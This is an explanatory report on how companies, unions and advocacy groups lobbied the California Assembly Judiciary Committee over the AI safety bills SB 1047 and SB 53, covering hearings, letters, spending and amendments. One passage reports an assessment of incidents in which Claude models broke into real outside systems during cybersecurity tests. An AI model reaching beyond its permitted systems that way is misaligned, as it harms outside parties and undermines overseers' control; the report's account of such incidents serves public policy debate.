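# Lobbying and advocacy before the California Assembly Judiciary Committee on AI bills

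## How the committee hears a bill, and the groups that came before it

The Assembly Judiciary Committee is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the legislature's lower house. Its twelve members review bills on civil law, which covers who can sue whom, on what grounds, and what a court can make the loser pay. Several of California's main artificial intelligence (AI) bills came before it in 2024 and 2025. They included SB 1047, on the safety of frontier models (the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models), and SB 53, its narrower successor. Companies, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups tried to shape these bills through letters, private meetings and testimony. The State Senate has its own Judiciary Committee, which heard many of the same bills and groups and keeps a separate record.

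### Why AI bills go to Judiciary

A California bill starts in one house and has to pass both. In each house it goes first to one or more policy committees, which examine its substance, then to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money, and then to the floor for a vote of all members. If the second house amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes it. Bills labeled "SB" begin in the Senate and those labeled "AB" begin in the Assembly, so SB 1047 and SB 53 had already passed the Senate when they reached the Assembly Judiciary Committee. AB 316, AB 1018 and AB 1064, which bear on responsibility for harm done by AI, came to the committee before passing either house.

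The Assembly Judiciary Committee is a policy committee. Its main subjects, according to its *Welcome to the Committee on Judiciary*, are family law, product liability, tort liability, the Civil Code and the Evidence Code. AI is not on that list, and AI bills usually go to the committee because of their enforcement sections. A bill may let the attorney general seek penalties, or create a private right of action, which lets individuals as well as public officials sue over a violation. It may also change existing tort law, under which people can sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. The staff's index for 2023–2024 lists SB 1047 under "Damages and Civil Penalties", alongside bills on avocado oil and rat poison. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (the Privacy Committee) also heard these bills and was more responsible for questions about the technology itself.

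Ash Kalra, a Democrat from San Jose, chaired the Judiciary Committee in both years and was still chair in September 2026. Diane Dixon, a Republican from Orange County, was vice chair through 2025; Alexandra Macedo has since succeeded her. A bill needs votes from a majority of the full membership, or seven of twelve, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The chair also has wide discretion, and many of the deadlines described below apply "unless the Chairperson deems otherwise".

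### From the letter to the microphone

A group's first formal step is to upload a position letter through the portal on the committee's website at least seven calendar days before the hearing. Under the Assembly Judiciary Committee's rules for 2025–2026, staff may ignore letters that arrive later or by another route. Staff need to note only letters that clearly state support for, or opposition to, the current version of the bill, so a group that wrote about an earlier draft may have to write again. Some groups take the formal position "oppose unless amended", which means they will drop their opposition if the author makes stated changes. CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues* (2025), a guide from the California Chamber of Commerce, has a chapter on how to write an effective lobbying letter.

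A single letter of opposition can also keep a bill off the consent calendar, where members vote on bills without testimony. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for July 2, the day it heard SB 1047, listed twenty bills, only two of them for consent.

The bill's author, the legislator who carries it, files a worksheet in the same period. The worksheet identifies any sponsor (an outside organization that proposes a bill, helps draft it and campaigns for it), describes the problem the bill should fix, and includes studies and a list of known supporters and opponents. The chair can refuse to consider a study submitted less than seven days before the hearing.

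Committee staff use the letters and the worksheet to write the committee analysis, which explains the bill, summarizes the arguments and lists the registered supporters and opponents. The committee had five lawyers for this work in both years. Members and the bill's author receive the analysis first, and the public generally gets it one working day before the hearing. The analysis is probably the fullest account of a bill that most members read when there are twenty bills on an agenda, so lobbyists have good reason to spend time with the staff who write it.

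Lobbyists meet those staff, and the members, in private. California does not require them to disclose which offices they visited or which lobbyist worked on which bill, as the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2025) noted in its analysis of lobbying reports. A CalMatters passage in the California State Senate's *What did California lawmakers talk about this year* says most bills are barely discussed in public before lawmakers act, "often after secret negotiations with lobbyists". Anyone reconstructing influence on the committee has to work from the letters, the bill analysis and the changes in the bill's text that came before and after those meetings.

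Much of the change to a bill happens before anyone testifies. Authors must submit substantive amendments at least eleven days before the hearing. A later change normally takes the bill off the agenda, and an author gets at most three hearing dates. Changes an author works out with the staff can appear in the analysis as committee amendments, which the author then accepts at the hearing.

A bill unrelated to AI shows the sequence well. In the July 2 transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Senator Steven Glazer presented SB 827, which gave subpoena power to the inspector general of BART, the Bay Area's rail system. Unions had objected to the bill. The committee amendments required the inspector general to tell employees that they could have a union representative present, and to seek voluntary cooperation before issuing a subpoena. Three unions, including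 SEIU California, then spoke only to withdraw their opposition. The public did not see the bargaining that led to this result.

At the hearing, each side has two main witnesses, who get about two minutes apiece. Supporters arrange their slots with the author's office and opponents settle theirs among themselves, so the committee does not choose the witnesses. Outside groups share roughly eight minutes of prepared argument on a bill, however many of them have a stake in it. Everyone else gives position-only testimony, stating just a name, an organization and a position, which lets members see how broad a coalition is and who took the trouble to come. Kalra read out the same rules at a hearing in March 2026, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026).

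The committee no longer takes testimony by teleconference, which favors groups with someone already in Sacramento. On July 2, 2024, Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California supported a bill on housing lawsuits and later opposed SB 1047. Cassie Gilson, a contract lobbyist, spoke for the building industry on the housing bill and for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on SB 1047.

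Authors who bring a bill to the committee agree to report any substantial amendments made after a favorable vote. The bill may then have to return to the committee.

### Few bills die there

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2023–2024 Bill Summary* lists the outcomes of all 513 bills that came before the committee in that two-year session. Of these, 286 (56 percent) became law or were adopted, and the governor vetoed 37. Another 150 failed elsewhere in the legislature.

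Of the 513 bills, 38 died in the committee and two more failed there, so it stopped 40 in all, just under 8 percent. The summary incorrectly gives the number that died as 30. Its own columns show 34 Assembly bills and 4 Senate bills, and its categories add up to 513 only with 38. The committee stopped a larger share of Assembly bills (35 of 354, about 10 percent) than of Senate bills (5 of 159, about 3 percent).

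The first year of the next session looked similar. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2025 Bill Summary* (2025) lists 306 bills. By November, 157 had become law or been adopted, the governor had vetoed 17, and 18 were still in the committee. One Senate bill had failed there, although the table gives the total number of failed bills as zero.

An opponent therefore has a better chance of defeating a bill almost anywhere else. In Judiciary, the realistic aim is usually to change the text, for instance by narrowing who can sue or lowering a penalty. The figures don't measure how often that worked, because they cover every subject from adoption to water rights, and a bill counts as passed even if its author gave up its central provision to get seven votes.

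### The opponents

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) is the broadest of the business groups. It has more than 13,000 members, which together employ a quarter of the state's private workforce, and over two-thirds of these members have 100 employees or fewer. CalChamber's *Board of Directors Bios* lists executives of Sony Interactive Entertainment, Comcast, JPMorgan Chase and Boeing among its directors. CalChamber's members therefore include businesses that use AI and some that build it, and new liability could apply to both.

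TechNet is a trade association for technology companies. Transparency USA's *Technology Network (Technet) California PAC* lists Google and Amazon among the donors to the group's state political action committee. CalMatters' *Tech Net* records the group as opposing SB 1047 in 2024 but supporting a working group on AI in public schools that year.

Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) describes the organization as a "center-left tech industry policy coalition". The group says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. It presents the industry's case in terms that may appeal to Democrats, who hold a large majority in the legislature.

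The Civil Justice Association of California has the most direct interest in this committee. It is a business-backed group that works to limit lawsuits against companies, so any bill that creates a new private right of action concerns it, regardless of the product involved.

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with large investments in AI startups, so rules on model developers can affect the value of those investments. Gilson, its lobbyist on SB 1047, is a partner in Axiom Advisors, which Capitol Weekly ranked as the top-earning lobbying firm in Sacramento in the third quarter of 2025.

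### The supporters

The supporters were a looser alliance, and only some, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, started from a concern about catastrophic risk. The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research institute whose director, Dan Hendrycks, testified for SB 1047 as one of the bill's sponsors.

Encode, a youth organization then called Encode Justice, was also a sponsor of SB 1047. Sunny Gandhi, then its vice president of political affairs, told the committee that it had over 1,000 members and existed to give young people a say in how AI affects their future.

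The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, had a different focus from the others. It belongs to a national network that campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 included CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster for researchers and small firms. CalCompute fits the network's agenda more closely than safety testing does.

Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI safety policy, joined Encode and Economic Security California Action as a sponsor of SB 53 in 2025.

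SEIU California is the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and its members include public employees. It takes positions on hundreds of bills a session and often appeared before the committee long before AI came up. Its interest in AI is in how employers and public agencies use it. TechEquity, a smaller advocacy group, works on how the technology industry affects workers and tenants.

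### What they spent

Of the groups profiled here, CalChamber and SEIU reported the most lobbying spending. CalMatters (2024) put CalChamber's state lobbying in 2023 at more than $3.4 million and the SEIU council's at $3.9 million. San Jose Inside's *Lobbyists Spent More Than $500M in Sacramento Last Year* lists CalChamber at $5,376,949 and SEIU at $3,396,963 for 2024. Their totals for the two-year session were about $8.8 million and $7.3 million, respectively. None of the other groups ranked among the top ten spenders in either year, so each spent less than about $3.4 million a year.

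These totals cover all of a group's lobbying, and nobody can separate out the share spent on AI. KQED reported that in the first quarter of 2024 alone, CalChamber worked on more than 100 bills and also lobbied the workplace safety, utilities and privacy regulators. The nearly equal totals for CalChamber and SEIU therefore don't show how their efforts on SB 1047 compared.

Company payments to trade groups further complicate the comparison. Google spent nearly $11.9 million on lobbying in 2024, much of it in the third quarter, when it was fighting a media bill and AI regulation. That total includes $7 million paid to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that also opposed SB 1047 before the committee. Both organizations must report the payment, so adding their totals counts it twice. The Markup (2025) found that Google also pays CalChamber to influence bills on which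 the company takes no public position.

Most of the lobbying figures reported for the 2025–2026 session are for companies. According to Route Fifty (2026), Meta spent at least $4.6 million on state lobbying in 2025, far more than in any earlier year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. Google had disclosed nearly $700,000 for 2025 by that September. Across all industries, clients paid lobbying firms more than $351 million that year, according to Capitol Weekly.

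Some of these companies spend more on campaigns than on lobbying. CalMatters estimated that Meta spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, including $20 million for a committee backing candidates who favor AI deregulation. By late October 2026, technology interests had supplied at least a fifth of the contributions to outside groups spending on legislative races (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*).

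CalMatters also compared lobbying groups' positions with bill outcomes for 2023–2024. It found that corporate lobbying succeeded about 60 percent of the time, while SEIU succeeded on nearly 70 percent of its bills. CalMatters counted a success when a group opposed a bill that failed or supported one that passed the legislature. A group that won the amendments it wanted in Judiciary but stayed formally opposed would count as having lost if the bill passed.

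## The 2024 fight over SB 1047: letters, testimony and amendments

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. When it reached the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2, only one legislator had voted against it, in the Senate's 32–1 vote to pass it. The Privacy Committee had approved it 8–0 two weeks earlier, but Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that the three Republicans on that committee did not vote. Two of them, Joe Patterson and Diane Dixon, also sat on Judiciary.

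### What the bill required

The bill's main duties fell on developers of "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Wiener told the committee's staff that no existing model was thought to be that large. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model (train it further on new data) also counted as a developer.

The bill's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

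The committee analysis, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces, sets out developers' duties under the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests the developer would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Each year a senior executive had to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

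The attorney general could sue over violations. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

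Staff noted that most of the bill lay outside the committee's jurisdiction. The committee was responsible only for the penalties, the whistleblower protections and some guidance on jury instructions. The letters and testimony covered much more than these provisions.

### The letters

The opposition began as a coalition of nine business groups, which had registered against the bill by the time the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on April 2. Forty-one organizations had registered in favor. The committee's staff quoted several of the opponents' letters in *SB 1047* (2024). A group of industry associations argued that federal agencies were already writing safety standards for large models and that California would add conflicting ones. CalChamber (2024) also argued that week that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

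Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill favored the largest existing models, and models built on top of them, over new competitors. Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, thought the bill would help small firms. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already controlled access to computing power and large models, and that the bill would make cloud companies and frontier developers publish their prices and stop discriminating between customers. Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute but later urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

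By July the Assembly Judiciary Committee's list of opponents had grown to about 170, and its list of supporters to only about 47. Most of the new opponents were startups. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises young companies, wrote on behalf of dozens of them. Its letter was one of two from opponents that the committee's staff quoted at length, both without dates. Y Combinator argued that responsibility for misuse belongs to the people who misuse a model, that the computing threshold was arbitrary, and that a mandatory "kill switch" might amount to a ban on open-source AI.

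Y Combinator also warned that the bill was vague enough to cover Google's search algorithm. That seems inconsistent with the text, since a model had to pass both the computing and the cost thresholds. Staff had answered the kill-switch claim in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) by pointing out that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

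The other letter came from CalChamber, TechNet, the Civil Justice Association of California and several more business groups. They called the bill's standards vague and perhaps impossible to meet. Part of their letter seems to be about an earlier draft. The groups objected that developers would have to show that a model had no "hazardous capability" and did not come close to having one. That test came from an exemption that Wiener had agreed at the June hearing to remove, according to the CalMatters transcript.

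Andreessen Horowitz also registered opposition, but staff did not quote it. The big developers were more cautious. Google took an "oppose unless amended" position and Meta registered only "concerns", while OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear on the committee's lists. CalChamber and another trade group that Google paid opposed the bill outright.

Before the hearing, Wiener circulated a six-page letter answering his critics. Kalra told him at the hearing that the letter was "very thorough" and dealt with many of the concerns.

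The campaign also reached members directly. Patterson said people from all over the world had contacted him by email, text message and Facebook since the Privacy Committee hearing. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told the committee that people in the organization had received threats and that others had tried to undermine its credibility. Gandhi did not say who was responsible.

### Liability

Laura Bennett, CalChamber's main witness, told the committee that the bill made developers "guarantee that they can prevent certain harms" or face civil and criminal liability. In the CalMatters transcript, she compares this to making the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody could ever use it to build a dangerous car. The designer would be automatically liable for any injury, even if the engine had no defect and someone else had built the car. She argued that the law should hold people accountable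 for the harm they cause by misusing AI.

Wiener replied that the bill required no guarantee and did not impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken every proper precaution. In response to the engine comparison, he said that someone who deliberately crashes a plane is responsible for the crash, but the law still expects manufacturers to follow safety protocols when they design planes. He added that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under tort law, and called his bill "profoundly more narrow" because it gave private parties no such right.

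The bill's text supports Wiener on whether developers had to guarantee that their models would never cause certain harms. A developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, which the bill said did not mean full or even practical certainty. In the annual certification, an executive swore that the company had complied with the bill, and Wiener said the perjury provision would catch deliberate lies and not honest mistakes. In February 2025, CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) again described the bill as requiring such a guarantee.

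Bennett's claim about misuse by third parties was better supported. The protocol had to cover copies of the model that other people had modified, unless they had fine-tuned it enough for the result to count as a new model. Developers therefore had to anticipate how others might modify and use their models.

Wiener's comparison with tort law was also incomplete, because the bill left tort law in place and developers would have faced the attorney general as well as private plaintiffs. Wiener told Patterson that the state could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. But under the text before the committee, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty for any violation, whether or not it had led to harm. Wiener's description became roughly accurate only in August, after further amendments.

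### Open models and China

The other main witness against the bill was Ion Stoica, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the data company Databricks. He was concerned about open models, which anyone can download and modify. He predicted that if the bill passed, "within one year we will all use open source models developed overseas", probably in China, because Californian developers would stop releasing open models and the Chinese ones were already competitive. He cited Chatbot Arena, a ranking he said his group at Berkeley had created, in which three of the top six open models were Chinese. He added that researchers would leave for places with fewer restrictions.

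Kalra asked Wiener about open models, and Wiener said that people could already sue an open-source developer if someone used its model to do harm. Wiener had also changed the bill in response to complaints from open-source developers. One amendment clarified that a developer did not have to be able to shut down a model that was no longer in its possession. Another treated a model that someone else had fine-tuned past a set threshold as a new model, for which the original developer was no longer responsible.

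These amendments addressed the objection about shutdown but did less about lighter modifications, such as removing a model's safeguards, which can take far less computing power than the threshold. The original developer still had to account for such changes before release.

Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese open models spread in the United States anyway. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customize and worked well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Stoica had predicted only what would happen if the bill became law, so this does not prove him wrong, and the bill might have sped up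 the shift. But price and quality were evidently enough to drive adoption without SB 1047, so the bill looks less important than he suggested.

### Whether to wait

Assemblymember Damon Connolly, a Democrat, asked the opponents whether the state should rely on voluntary commitments when the potential harm was catastrophic. He also asked whether they had signed any themselves. Stoica responded to the first question, but nobody answered the second.

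Stoica argued that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund a research institute that would study how models work and publish credible benchmarks. Companies would then compete to do well on them, and if they refused, lawmakers could require testing later. He pointed out that nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died by the time the government regulated car safety in the 1960s.

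Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety doubted that companies would keep their promises without a law. He said that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and announced it on a Friday evening so that nobody would notice. Microsoft had done something similar, he said, and safety staff had been leaving OpenAI. Gandhi compared AI to social media, saying that lawmakers had let companies set the agenda there for twenty years. Gandhi also said that almost every major AI developer had made similar safety commitments at a summit in Seoul about a month earlier, and that the bill would simply write them into law.

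Those commitments were awkward for the opponents, because if the tests did not exist yet, it was unclear what the companies had promised to do. Stoica could fairly answer that a company can more easily keep a promise to test when it chooses the test and no court will review it.

Some of the risks have since become less hypothetical. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. By Anthropic's account, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These incidents resemble the loss of control that SB 1047's reporting rules were meant to reveal. They caused nothing like the mass casualties or $500 million in damage that the bill was written to prevent, so they support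 the case for testing and reporting more than they support the forecasts of catastrophe.

### Patterson's questions and the position-only testimony

Patterson thought developers should test their models, but he worried that the penalties were "heavy handed" for a kind of testing that had barely begun, and that they might drive investment away from California. Wiener said that the attorney general had too few resources to sue except in extreme cases. A company could not avoid the bill by leaving California, since it applied to any developer doing business in the state.

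Patterson was not persuaded that the bill was the "light touch" Wiener had called it, and said nobody on either side had described it to him that way. He also asked why the attorney general needed a new power if people could already sue. Wiener answered that the bill would tell developers what testing they had to do, making it less likely that anyone would need to bring a tort case. When Patterson asked whether Newsom would sign it, Wiener said he could not speak for the governor.

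Six people gave position-only testimony in favor of SB 1047. They represented Consumer Watchdog, SEIU California, TechEquity, a startup called Momentum, and two of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Eleven spoke against, for twelve organizations:

- **Technology groups and investors:** TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Andreessen Horowitz, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association and Context Fund, which spoke for open-source developers.
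- **Other business groups:** the Civil Justice Association of California, the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, the Orange County Business Council, the Bay Area Council, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and California Life Sciences. The last of these was "oppose unless amended".

### The committee's amendments and the vote

Wiener opened his presentation by accepting the amendments in the committee analysis, which he had worked out with the committee. The most substantial expanded whistleblower protections. The earlier text protected employees who reported that their company was breaking the new law. Staff thought this was too narrow and cited a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies said that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. The amended bill also protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable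 risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover.

The enforcement section was entirely new. Staff had found that the old one told courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable without giving a legal standard and authorized punitive damages in a confusing way. The new section listed the unlawful acts and the remedies, and applied joint liability to companies that had structured themselves to escape responsibility. It also let the state Labor Commissioner enforce some of the whistleblower provisions, so the attorney general would no longer be the only official who could sue.

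Other changes narrowed the bill by excluding from "critical harm" any harm from information that people could find elsewhere, or harm done by other software to which the model had not materially contributed. This partly addressed the complaint that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse. Bennett said that CalChamber was still studying the amendments but expected its objections to remain.

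Several groups asked for changes they did not get:

| Group | Request |
|---|---|
| BSA, a software trade association | Regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of AI in general |
| California Life Sciences | Exempt health care from the shutdown requirement |
| Oakland Privacy | Add a limited private right of action |

Kalra said that the bill struck "the appropriate balance" between safety and innovation, and left the roll open so that absent members could vote later. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the final count as 9–1 but does not list the committee votes by name. The committee had nine Democrats, all of whom later voted for the bill on the Assembly floor, so the no vote probably came from one of the three Republicans: Dixon, Patterson or Kate Sanchez. The other two members did not vote.

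### The August amendments and the veto

The opponents won larger concessions after the bill left Judiciary. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it 11–3 on August 15 with amendments that removed the penalty of perjury, and with it the basis for the claim that developers could go to prison. Developers would instead send the attorney general an ordinary statement of compliance (Carnegie Endowment 2024). The amendments also eliminated the Frontier Model Division, leaving a smaller board, and withdrew the Labor Commissioner's power to sue, which the Judiciary amendments had granted. One change went against the opponents, moving the start of annual outside audits up two years to 2026.

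The attorney general could now sue only after a critical harm had occurred or when one was imminent. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, Anthropic had asked for this change, which greatly weakened the bill. In its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, presented the new limit as reassurance for developers.

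The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His veto message objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. BSA had made much the same complaint to the Judiciary Committee. An override was unlikely. Wiener had reminded Patterson in July that the legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century.

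## SB 53 in 2025: no opposition at the hearing, then objections as the bill grew

Wiener returned to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 1, 2025, with SB 53, which revived CalCompute and the whistleblower protections from the vetoed SB 1047. In the CalMatters transcript, he says these two parts "were not at the center of the controversy" in 2024. SB 53 did not yet require developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents or hire auditors. The Senate had passed it 37–0 in May.

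Wiener warned members that the bill might grow. Newsom had convened a working group of experts on frontier models after vetoing SB 1047, and its final report had come out in June. Wiener said the report contained some "very solid recommendations" and that he was discussing with the Privacy Committee which ones to add.

### The hearing on July 1

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed to a gap in whistleblower law that the committee's staff had noted a year earlier. California already protected employees who reported that their employer was breaking the law, but few laws yet covered the risks of advanced AI. SB 53 would protect employees who reported a foreseeable and material risk of extreme harm, or false statements by their employer about such a risk.

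Calvin described the protection as carefully targeted. It covered only very large developers and extremely severe harms, and to be protected, employees had to report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The bill would not protect someone who went to a newspaper instead.

Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, argued for CalCompute. Olle said very few companies controlled the computing power that AI research needs, which gave them an outsized say in what gets developed and who benefits. Stanford had 300 of the specialized chips, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Olle pointed to New York, where a public consortium called Empire AI already had more than 200 researchers at work. The Little Hoover Commission, a California oversight agency, had also made public computing the top recommendation of its report on AI.

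The gap is real, although Microsoft rents out much of its computing power, so not all of its 1.8 million chips are for its own research. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan the cluster but would not have bought any chips, and even the consortium depended on the legislature providing money. The state agency in charge later estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

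Three more people spoke in support: Mario Guerrero for the University of California, Lea-Ann Tratten for Secure AI Project, and Tracy Rosenberg for Oakland Privacy. Kalra then asked whether anyone opposed the bill, and nobody came forward. Alexandra Macedo, a Republican, seconded the motion. The committee passed the bill 12–0, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

Business groups did not oppose SB 53 at the Judiciary Committee hearing, but that did not mean they supported it. Two weeks later, at a July 16 hearing, CalChamber's Ronak Daylami said that the group had taken no position on the earlier version and had been talking with Wiener's office since before he introduced the bill (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

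The main criticism on July 1 came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who sat on Judiciary, chaired the Privacy Committee and wanted a stronger bill. She objected that the whistleblower protections applied only to risks that threatened at least 100 people, and asked Wiener, "Do you have to kill a hundred people?" The threshold counted serious injuries as well as deaths, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative also considered it too high in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*.

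Bauer-Kahan said the committee analysis explained why the bill might need a broader definition of whistleblowing. Kalra agreed that the section could use "some fine tuning" and left it to Wiener and the Privacy Committee to work out.

### Safety protocols, reporting and audits

A week after the vote, Wiener greatly expanded SB 53. The July 8 text applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It set no safety standards of its own, but it required these developers to publish a safety protocol explaining how they tested for and addressed catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report any critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days.

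Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further changes in their analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and Wiener accepted them at the July 16 hearing. One cut the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, which partly met Bauer-Kahan's objection. Others required annual independent audits from 2030, set penalties of up to $10 million, and gave developers 24 hours to report an incident that put people in imminent danger. The amendments also exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

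The committee approved the enlarged bill 10–0, but with less enthusiasm than Judiciary had shown. Macedo did not vote this time, though she said she looked forward to supporting the bill on the floor. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, voted yes but complained that members had only about a week to digest the new material and that the analysis ran to 53 pages. She urged Wiener to spend the next two months working with the opponents.

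SB 53 never went back to Judiciary, so that committee never voted on the civil penalties.

### The objections

Six organizations had registered against the bill by July 16, compared with about 170 against SB 1047 a year earlier. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, took "oppose unless amended" positions.

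CalChamber's coalition objected most strongly to using a developer's size as a proxy for risk. It pointed out in its letter that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a highly capable model with far fewer resources than the largest American companies, and that Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring small models. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Robert Boykin of TechNet added that the bill covered every model from a company that passed the computing threshold, including low-risk ones.

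Wiener replied that he did not want to "sweep up startups", and two months later he said a startup should not have the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI. A law based on a model's capabilities would leave out some harmless products of large companies, as the coalition wanted, but it would also cover small companies that Wiener had chosen to exempt.

Chamber of Progress made a weaker version of the argument. It criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the July 8 text no longer contained. It also warned of a heavy burden on startups, although very few startups could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

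The opponents also feared that the required disclosures would help attackers. The coalition compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards online. Wiener answered that developers could redact trade secrets. The bill also let them redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity or public safety, but they had to describe and justify what they removed. Chamber of Progress thought that even those descriptions might reveal too much.

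On audits, Daylami said that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. The committee's staff had argued the opposite in the July analysis, writing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. Bauer-Kahan used Daylami's point about expertise to defend the rest of the bill, which let companies write their own safety protocols and then required them to comply.

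Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who helped create what became Google Docs, testified for the bill. He called AI development "as much alchemy as engineering" and said he had never seen a technology its builders understood so poorly. On that view, the state needs the disclosures because the companies cannot yet predict the risks either.

### What changed by September

Wiener narrowed the bill in early September, after it had passed the Appropriations Committee. The four changes below were among the largest.

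| Provision | July 17 text | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors working on catastrophic risk | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Daylami had publicly asked for audits to be removed, so that change fits this explanation. The other three changes in the table match the opponents' stated requests less closely.

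The coalition objected to any threshold based on a developer's size and had not asked for a higher revenue threshold. In September it made the same objection to the new figure. Its July letter asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty applied. The letter did not ask for a lower maximum penalty, since the bill contained no penalty amounts at the time.

The new penalties were harsher for minor violations. Under the July text, a harmless and unknowing violation, such as publishing a report late, carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a developer had 30 days to fix a first one. The September text removed the $10,000 cap and the 30 days, and set a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount to depend on the violation's severity. The July text's $10 million maximum had applied only to repeat violations of the worst kind, and the maximum for a first violation of that kind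 was already $1 million.

In its letter, the coalition objected to calling contractors "employees" because that might confuse their legal status elsewhere. It suggested "covered person", which would have included both contractors and employees. The final text used "covered employee" and left contractors out, which went further than the coalition had asked.

Less prominent changes followed the July letter more closely:

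- **Catastrophic risk:** The coalition objected to counting harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The new definition kept only the single incident. It also excluded publicly available information, lawful federal activity and harm to which the model had not materially contributed, all of which resemble items on the coalition's list.
- **The attorney general:** The coalition did not want the attorney general to decide which developers the law covered. Under the new text, the Department of Technology would only recommend changes to the legislature.
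- **Transparency reports:** The coalition wanted developers to be able to rely on the model cards they already published. The new text allowed this.
- **False statements:** The coalition wanted the ban to cover only intentional or reckless ones. It got an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

In September, the coalition was still asking for the 60-day correction period and for a clear rule that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified.

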